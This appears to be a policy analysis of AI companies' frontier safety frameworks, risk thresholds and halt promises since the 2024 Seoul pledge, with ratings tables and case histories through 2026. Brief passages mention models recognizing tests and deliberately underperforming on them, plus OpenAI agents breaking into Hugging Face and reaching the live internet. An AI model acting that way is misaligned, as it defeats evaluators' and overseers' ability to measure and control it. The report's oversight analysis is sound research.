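The economic threshold would be very hard for a developer to apply. No test before release could show whether a model will leave large populations destitute, since that depends on employers and on welfare policy. The weapons threshold is easier to test, and the paper defines it numerically. A model crosses it by raising an attacker's chance of success, or the quality of an attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage, or by taking novices halfway to expert performance, if that is a gain of at least ten points.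 The researchers chose halfway partly because once a model's weights are published, other people can enhance it and the developer can't recall it.

The 25-point test shows how a capability threshold can hide a tolerance for risk. If an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 25% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all five is about 0.1%. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 40%, the chance of completing all five rises to about 1%. That is the same increase as in the worked example, where it added 0.09 attacks a year before safeguards. The model would still pass the 25-point test, because each stage gained only 15 points. It might fail the halfway test, depending on how well experts do.

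Deception is harder to measure because the model may deceive the people testing it. As a substitute, the Berkeley researchers suggest checking whether the model can tell a test from real use. A model that guesses would be right half the time. They would treat 60% accuracy as intolerable unless there were strong evidence that the model's aims match those of its developers. They have less confidence in this number than in the general rule, and acknowledge that a deceptive model could score 50% by answering at random.

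For misinformation, they propose no single number because the harm depends on where people use the model. An error rate that is acceptable in advice about houseplants could lead to patients' deaths in a hospital. They would set stricter limits for sensitive fields. If a model's answers were too uncertain and the estimated risk was high, they would keep it out of those fields but allow development to continue.

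The Berkeley proposals are much stricter than the Seoul pledge in one respect. Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because attackers could easily get around nearly all of those available in early 2025. Under these thresholds, a model's capabilities could make it intolerable however well its developer protected it. Raman and colleagues also oppose letting companies set the thresholds, and cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should do so.

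### Common thresholds for all companies

Governments have not agreed on shared thresholds, so each company writes its own. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as of about April 2026. For cyber risk, OpenAI's thresholds were based on what a model could do and Google DeepMind's on how much additional harm to expect, while Anthropic had none. The companies also rely heavily on private tests, so outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold. One company can therefore use a weaker threshold than its rivals while claiming to keep the same promise, which puts pressure on the rivals to weaken theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of ratings, criticizes one company's risk tolerances as vague and lacking probabilities.

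Two models from April 2026 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, the level below Critical, and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, contained no cyber threshold, so any restrictions on Mythos Preview were the company's own choice.

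Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, with a shared test, that any company could make stricter. For cyber risk, a model would reach the first level by completing that simulated attack within a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. No model had done so before 2026. Higher levels would cover finding unknown flaws in software and breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

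The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the chosen formula, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. The fixed budget of 100 million tokens is a bigger problem, because models do better on the simulated attack when they can use more tokens, with no sign of leveling off, and a criminal can pay for more.

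The researchers also estimated the damage in dollars. Starting from global cybercrime costs of $500 billion a year, they calculated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Restricting access to vetted customers would reduce the increase to about $0.3 billion. Their benchmark for acceptable harm was $1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risk.

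These figures depend heavily on uncertain estimates and assumptions. The 90% confidence interval for the starting figure runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose the values for the effects of restricted access themselves. Their two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a large company would succeed, 60% and 8.4%, differ sevenfold. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help.

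Anterola and colleagues consider their firmest result to be that public access exceeds the benchmark even at the low end of the range for cybercrime costs. But the benchmark hardly distinguishes between models. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds about $50 billion, almost all of it through phishing and other simple crimes. California's figure is for a single incident, but the researchers compare it with a year of crime worldwide. They are right to base their floor on the simulated attack rather than the dollar estimate.

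They found no usable floor for biological risk, although the companies' wording is more similar here. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection. Models already help a great deal with planning, and GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on a test of practical virology where experts averaged about 22%. But if an attacker has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a usable weapon, even a perfect plan leaves the overall chance of a successful attack below one in a thousand. A useful threshold would therefore have to measure help with the hardest stages, which are obtaining, preparing and spreading the pathogen.

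No existing test does this in a way that other companies could repeat. Anthropic's trials come closest. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio rose to 1.97, just below the company's warning level of two. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so the changes may be noise, or the newer model may have recognized the test and given less help than it could. Forecasts are also hard to check, because the record of deliberate biological attacks is very short and contains practically no successful sophisticated attacks from modern times. Anterola and colleagues describe what a floor would look like once specialists have estimated how much AI helps at each stage, but say that companies cannot apply it yet.

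Their most usable proposal concerns the automation of AI research. The worry is that models will speed up the development of better models until people can no longer keep up with the dangers. OpenAI's threshold describes progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months, while Anthropic's describes double the normal progress over a year. The two are similar, because three months at five times the normal speed yields 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual, and a year at double speed also yields 12 extra months. The proposed common floor is progress at five times the trend for at least three months, measured by a company's scores on a combined index of AI tests.

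Mythos Preview did not reach the threshold. Anthropic's score had risen from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year, which was 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend of about 16 points a year.

This floor has a serious gap, because a company that progressed at four times the trend for a whole year would never cross it, even though it would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times as much as either company's threshold implies. The measure also records a speed-up that happened before the newest model could contribute, and it doesn't separate automated research from other causes, such as more computing power. Anterola and colleagues answer that faster progress makes other AI risks worse whatever its cause, which is a fair reason to keep the simpler measure.

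### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

Under nearly all of these thresholds, a model either crosses the line or does not. Jackson and colleagues object that a yes-or-no verdict hides how confident anyone is in it and is difficult to update. They propose using Bayesian networks, which engineers already use to study rare accidents such as ship collisions.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows. Each fact has a probability, and each arrow represents how one fact affects another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a model writes phishing emails as well as an expert. The chance of a surge in successful fraud is 50% if it does and 10% if it does not. The overall chance of a surge is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%. If new tests raise the first probability to 80%, the chance of a surge rises to 42%. A real network would have many more facts,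 including how well email filters work and how cheaply criminals can get the model.

The method can combine several kinds of evidence. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, an automated system researched its targets and sent them phishing messages, and 54% clicked on the link. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. Reported phishing attacks also roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. The count alone does not show how much of the increase AI caused, but a network could combine it with experiments, tests of models and expert opinion. Analysts could also use the network to find which improvement in AI would raise the risk most, or which defense would lower it most.

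Jackson and colleagues do not set a definitive threshold, and their phishing network is only an illustration. A real network would face some of the same problems. There is little data on crimes that involve AI, experts disagree about how serious the threats are, and security companies may exaggerate dangers that help them sell products. Simple networks often treat an attack as either a success or a failure, which ignores partial successes. Somebody would also have to keep revising the network as criminals changed their methods.

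A good network would still be better than a word like "meaningful", because readers could see which assumption most affects the result and change it. But it would not establish whether a 42% chance of a surge in fraud is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues think society should decide that, and point out that the people who would suffer from AI-enabled attacks have little say in the decision.

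## What the signatories published

The Seoul signatories pledged to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. By March, METR (2025) had counted 12 frameworks. Ten came from the 16 companies that had signed in Seoul, and two from the four that joined three days before the deadline.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before they signed, according to METR's first comparison in August 2024. Meta published its framework a week before the deadline and Microsoft two days before. xAI released a draft in February 2025 but did not publish a final version until that August.

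The table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, as it stood in December 2025.

| Home country | Published a framework | Published none | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Inflection AI | IBM |
| South Korea | Naver | – | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute | – |
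| Canada | Cohere | – | – |
| France | – | Mistral AI | – |
| China | – | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai | – |

Nine of the 11 American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries.

There is little sign that the list has grown since. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues revised *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) in March 2026, they named the same 12 companies with published frameworks and the same six without. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish one. Twelve of 20 is therefore the best figure for the end of 2026, although it would miss any framework that a smaller signatory has published since the spring.

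Sources disagree on whether Zhipu has published a framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded the company's framework as published and partly implemented. That entry may be based on Zhipu's own account, since the record relies on survey answers for some other developers. A month later METR listed no such document, and the institute's 2026 index is consistent with METR's list.

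Mistral may have written a framework without publishing it. The company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Under that code, developers of the riskiest models give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may hold a document that the public has never seen. Sharing a framework only with regulators would not fulfill the Seoul promise to publish one.

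### Whether IBM and Samsung count

METR puts IBM and Samsung in a category of their own. IBM has summarized its existing governance practices but has not produced a framework for managing severe AI risks. Samsung has published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on devices such as phones instead of in data centers. In March 2025, METR described both companies' publications as "similar documents" that responded to the Seoul pledge. Stelling and colleagues don't count either company among those that published or those that didn't.

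Counting both gives 14 of 20. The stricter count is better because the signatories pledged a framework focused on severe risks, and under the looser count nearly every large company could comply by describing its existing ethics policy.

IBM's summary fails that test. Samsung's document is at least a safety framework, but it probably covers models that the pledge does not, because a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to match the most advanced ones. Samsung could reply that it has no frontier models, and the Seoul text has no rule for a signatory without any.

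METR's count also includes a borderline case, Cohere, whose framework deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere declines to plan for nuclear weapons or self-replicating models because it considers the research on them immature.

### The Midas Project's grades

The companies pledged to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It assessed the quality of each company's written commitments and, where there was evidence, whether the company was carrying them out.

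Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. METR's list of companies that had published a framework included ten of the 16 original signatories, but according to the tracker, only six had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. The other ten included Meta and xAI, which had each published something, and Mistral, which had not.

The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It was more positive about the companies' choice of risks, because many of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had addressed the dangers that safety researchers worry about most, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

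The tracker's author described the grades as one opinionated view and warned readers not to take them too seriously. That is fair, since each grade combines the quality of a document with whatever is known about the company's conduct. The finding that a company published nothing is much more reliable than the difference between a B- and a C. The author had hoped that companies would compete to be the safest, or try different practices that lawmakers could later adopt. Instead, the frameworks seemed to differ mostly in how vague they were.

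### The SaferAI rating

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organization, produced a far more detailed assessment. They scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100% if there is little room for improvement. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

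The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can find the passage in dispute.

| Company | Overall score | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
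|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% |

The median overall score is 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they chose a demanding standard. But a company that adopted its peers' best provision on every criterion would score 51%, so most could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The best provisions often come from smaller developers. G42 has a management committee for AI risk and promises annual external audits, while Naver plans to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

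Governance has the largest gap between what companies do and the best practices of their peers. The median score is 20%, but a company that combined its peers' best practices would score 75%. Only Anthropic clearly has an executive dedicated to these risks. OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without its safety advisory group, and none of the 12 companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. These gaps matter for the Seoul pledge because paragraph VI requires companies to assign responsibilities and paragraph VIII concerns the role of outsiders.

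The rating covers only what companies wrote, so a company with careful staff would score badly if its document was short, and a company could ignore the impressive document that earned it a high score. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. The researchers disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

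Other reviewers rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail and makes firmer promises about monitoring. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, whose panel of seven experts also considers a company's wider practices, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- for their safety frameworks. Anthropic received the highest grade in that category, a B-.

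### Why companies score so badly on risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is a risk threshold by another name, and no company has published a complete one.

The scoring system makes high marks hard to earn. Four-fifths of the score depends on how the company states its risk tolerance, divided equally among a description in words, a scenario with a probability attached, and a fully numerical statement of both probability and harm. The remaining fifth is for how the company chooses that tolerance, such as by consulting the public or regulators. A company that described its tolerance perfectly in words but did nothing else would score only 27%. Meta, the highest scorer, earned 75% for its description, 10% for expressing a hope that researchers would learn to quantify risks, and nothing else.

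Some companies give numbers for harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI uses a lower figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company specifies how likely such an event would have to be before it became unacceptable. xAI's figure is therefore compatible with tolerating a one-in-a-million chance of 100 deaths or a one-in-ten chance.

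Blaming companies for all of this would be harsh, given how poor the forecasts are. Even the best practices combined would score only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, and the researchers suggest that adequate methods may not exist yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic kept a more specific list of worrying weapons capabilities but shared it only with selected organizations, including the AI Safety Institute.

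The difficulty of forecasting does not excuse the other low scores. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Naver and Cohere each scored just 10% for describing their risk tolerance in words, which requires no forecast. No company documented how it chose its tolerance, though Google DeepMind received a little credit for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. Paragraph II of the pledge asks companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds, so this omission falls short of the Seoul pledge as well as of an ideal framework.

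### How companies word their thresholds

The next table compares seven American developers, using wording that METR and Stelling et al. collected from the versions in force in December 2025. Where a company has several thresholds, the table gives one example.

| Company | Severe risks covered | How the company words the line | Closest equivalent to "intolerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks under assessment | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | Safeguards must bring risk to "acceptable levels" |
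| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" | "Risk acceptance criteria", though not for misalignment |
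| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe | Outcomes that Meta "must strive to prevent" |
| Microsoft | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Gives an expert "meaningful uplift" toward a new weapon, or a moderately skilled person toward a known one | "High" or "critical" risk |
| Amazon | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Has capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" | "Severe" risks |
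| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Could contribute to an attack causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | "Material and unjustifiable" risks |

None of these passages uses the word "intolerable". xAI's phrase is perhaps the closest, but it describes when the company might shut a system down, not a threshold set in advance. The seven companies largely agree on which dangers to watch for but differ on how much danger to accept.

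By METR's count, three of the 12 published frameworks, Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's, contain no capability thresholds. The pledge allows other kinds of threshold, so this does not necessarily break it. Nvidia, for instance, scores a risk by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to observe.

Some companies define the threshold by comparison with other developers. Under Meta's wording, a model that helps terrorists might not cross the threshold if a competitor's model would help them just as much. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors when it decides whether to deploy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended such flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That is a real problem, but the Seoul text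 makes no exception for what competitors do. If every company sets its threshold by comparison with the others, they can all become less safe without any of them crossing it.

Google DeepMind and xAI have also made their wording less precise. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework described a model that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The third refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Stelling and colleagues caution that these revisions may not reflect changes in practice, but neither company clearly justified them.

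Companies have continued to revise their documents in 2026. METR lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from that year, and the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also expanded or updated theirs as legal deadlines approached. In July, the institute was still asking Anthropic for numerical thresholds tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable ones.

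### Two thresholds against the Seoul test

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons comes fairly close to meeting the Seoul requirement that it be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

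The fixed baseline avoids the problem of small increases adding up from one model to the next. An evaluator could give the model to one group of novices, restrict another group to the kinds of tools that existed in 2021, and compare their results. This comparison will become harder as search engines and scientific software come to rely on AI, but it is possible in principle.

OpenAI's wording makes it possible to collect the right evidence, but it does not specify how large a difference counts as "meaningful". The trial therefore still might not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

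Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons is harder to assess. It applies to a model that provides "uplift in reference scenarios" to people with low to medium resources, causing additional "expected harm at severe scale". To check the company's conclusion, an outsider would need the scenarios, an estimate of how often attackers would succeed, and a definition of "severe", which Stelling and colleagues found the company does not provide. The previous version was more concrete and referred to scientific protocols that have both peaceful and military uses and to self-replicating weapons.

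Google DeepMind's threshold passes the Seoul test only if it is enough that the company's own staff can assess a breach. OpenAI's could pass a somewhat stricter test that requires outsiders to be able to run the same experiment and argue about the result. An independent assessor could not establish a breach of either threshold if the company objected.

### The Chinese signatories

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework that METR recognizes. One explanation is that they answer mainly to their own government and might reasonably see little use in a voluntary document beyond what it already requires. Providers of public chatbots and similar services in China must register models that could influence public opinion and have them pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk.

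However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that these rules deal primarily with harmful content and security, not the prevention of catastrophes. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" toward the most extreme risks. They credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers and with taking some precautions when it uses its own models internally.

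Chinese companies also have their own pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Seventeen companies, including Zhipu and 01.AI, signed it in December 2024. They promised to test models before release, attack them to find weaknesses, and fix the problems they discover. An update in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, and five more companies signed. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the original wording resembled the Seoul text, which it hoped more Chinese companies would sign in Paris. Two did, but signing has not led to publication.

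A domestic pledge to test models is not a substitute for a published threshold, and nothing obvious prevents a Chinese developer from writing one. In July 2025 the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a framework as an example for developers, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, much the same danger that American companies describe.

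A company that has not published a framework may still test its models. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul pledge, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Nationality cannot fully explain which companies have not published frameworks, since they include Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

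### What improved after Seoul

Despite these gaps, the pledge's supporters can point to the spread of frameworks. Only three signatories had a detailed one before Seoul. The November 2025 update to the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least 12. Most of the leading American developers now have one.

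The frameworks have also become a common format, and Bengio and colleagues describe them as a prominent way for companies to manage AI risks. Several developers added manipulation, misalignment or self-replication to their frameworks in 2025. Companies still differ in how often they test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether their most drastic measure is to pause development or to delete a model's weights. Because the documents are public, anyone can compare them and ask a company why it promises less than its competitors.

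Publishing the frameworks is useful even if the thresholds are weak. Stelling and colleagues could find xAI's deletions and Google DeepMind's looser wording only because both companies had published earlier versions. But they conclude that the current frameworks are better at helping companies develop their own practices than at helping outsiders hold them to account. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

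It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to the Seoul pledge. The cluster of publications in early February 2025 suggests that the deadline mattered, at least for companies such as Meta and Microsoft. All 12 companies on METR's list are signatories, while Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. But companies willing to publish a framework were probably also more willing to sign, and Anthropic and OpenAI had started publishing theirs well before the Seoul summit.

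## What companies did when models reached their thresholds

Since May 2025, several models have reached their developers' thresholds, or come so close that the developers could not be sure whether they had. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company's obligations at that point depended on its promises about halting, which differ a great deal between companies.

### Promises to halt

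The halt clause in the Seoul commitments covers both development and deployment. In December 2025, METR found that only half of the 12 published frameworks had provisions for halting both.

| What the company promised to halt | Companies, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
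| Neither | Cohere |

Amazon promised to withhold a dangerous model until it had better safeguards, but it could keep training the model in the meantime. The difference between pausing release and pausing training matters because thieves could steal a model before its release, and developers can correct some problems only during training, such as a model that has learned to deceive them.

Microsoft's promise is the clearest. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. G42 restricts deployment if it cannot prevent misuse, and pauses development if it cannot secure the model weights.

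Some of the other promises are weaker than the table suggests. Google DeepMind gives examples of when a risk would be acceptable for further development, so its promise to stop is mostly implied. Meta pauses development if a model seems to make a catastrophic scenario possible, then investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds the new scenarios to its framework and reassesses the model, which could then end up in a lower category without having changed.

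xAI had numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty. Both conditions are easy to check, but a model that lied 49% of the time would meet the second.

A few companies also allow themselves to relax their safeguards if competitors have weaker ones. OpenAI may do so if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind may accept security for a model's weights that only matches what other developers use for similar models.

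OpenAI's conditions would prevent it from weakening its safeguards in secret, but could still allow it to weaken them substantially. If a competitor published the weights of a model that could help novices make a pathogen, OpenAI could argue that weakening its own safeguards would add little danger, because a terrorist could already use the other model. OpenAI would still have to be more protective than the competitor, but weak safeguards could meet that requirement if the competitor had none.

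### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once had the most detailed plan for halting. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Most models needed only ASL-2, but a model that crossed the threshold for helping novices make weapons needed ASL-3, which required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

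If Anthropic could not provide ASL-3 safeguards immediately, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

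A footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. The promise to pause was therefore conditional, although many people outside the company understood it as unconditional.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed the promise on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed that it would no longer pause training or delay releases even if a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures, and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic put more emphasis on what it had learned about the policy's shortcomings over more than two years, and said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic's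 RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies on disclosure. The company publishes a roadmap for its safety work and regular Risk Reports, which outside experts may review. A separate section of the policy gives the company's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this structure and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

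The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred an open retreat to breaking the promise quietly later. Anthropic did announce the change and give reasons, as the Seoul text requires when a company's approach evolves. But Anthropic is still a signatory, and it is hard to see how a company can comply with the halt clause after giving up its promise to halt. It would have to argue that the text allowed the clause itself to evolve.

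### OpenAI rewrites its conditions for release

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The company replaced these rules on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps, and even "critical" ones if a competitor had already released something similar.

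The first of these changes is smaller than it sounds, because the old rules graded the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new ones label a model by its capabilities before safeguards. A model labeled High under the new system might have counted as medium under the old one if its safeguards were good. The clause about competitors more clearly loosened the rules.

OpenAI said it did this because safety would increasingly depend on safeguards. Until then, its models had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in the areas the framework tracked, but the company thought it was "on the cusp" of models that would be. It dropped the lower grades because they had played no practical part in its work. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research.

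Under the new framework, people inside the company make the decisions. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a person they choose, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still governed OpenAI's most important decisions in 2026. That May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties but called the framework "the foundation" of its approach. By August, the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI released its first Critical model the next month, before finishing the revision.

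### The main cases

| Date | Model or event | Threshold reached | Company's response | Did a written threshold cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out its ASL-3 weapons threshold | Released with ASL-3 safeguards | Yes |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as High for biology | Released with extra safeguards | Yes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None for cyberattacks | Access for selected organizations only | No |
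| July–August 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | None that OpenAI cited | Two-week pause in some training | No |
| August–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cybersecurity | Partial pause, then release with limits | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI agent reaches the live internet | None that OpenAI cited | Pause in training and testing | No |

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

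On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used that level. Its testers had ruled out that earlier models crossed the weapons threshold but could not rule it out for Opus 4, and the company applied the safeguards without waiting to establish whether the model had crossed it. Anthropic added filters that scanned conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave the servers that held the model's weights.

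OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and use software for people. The company treated the model as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI had described plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and consult outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

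In both cases, a threshold written in advance led the company to add safeguards that cost money and inconvenienced some legitimate users. Neither company had to stop, because each had the safeguards ready when it released the model. Each company's own staff decided that the safeguards were good enough, as the frameworks specified.

Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet eight days before it released Opus 4, the first model to which the standard applied. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems that handled the weights. This may have been a reasonable judgment, since such thefts are extremely hard to prevent.

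### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. This was stricter than either company's response in 2025.

No threshold required the restriction. Anthropic's policy had none for cyberattacks, and two months earlier the company had dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, kept the new approach based on roadmaps and reports. The company could therefore lift the restriction at any time. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

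That same month, OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5 under its cyber threshold, while Anthropic, which had no such threshold, withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic was more cautious partly because Mythos Preview was better at hacking. But the case shows that a company can recognize a danger and act on it without a written rule, which counts against the view that written thresholds are what make companies careful.

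Without a threshold set in advance, nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted in March how capable a model would have to be before the company restricted it. When Fable 5 came out, there was no earlier standard for judging whether the new safeguards were enough.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

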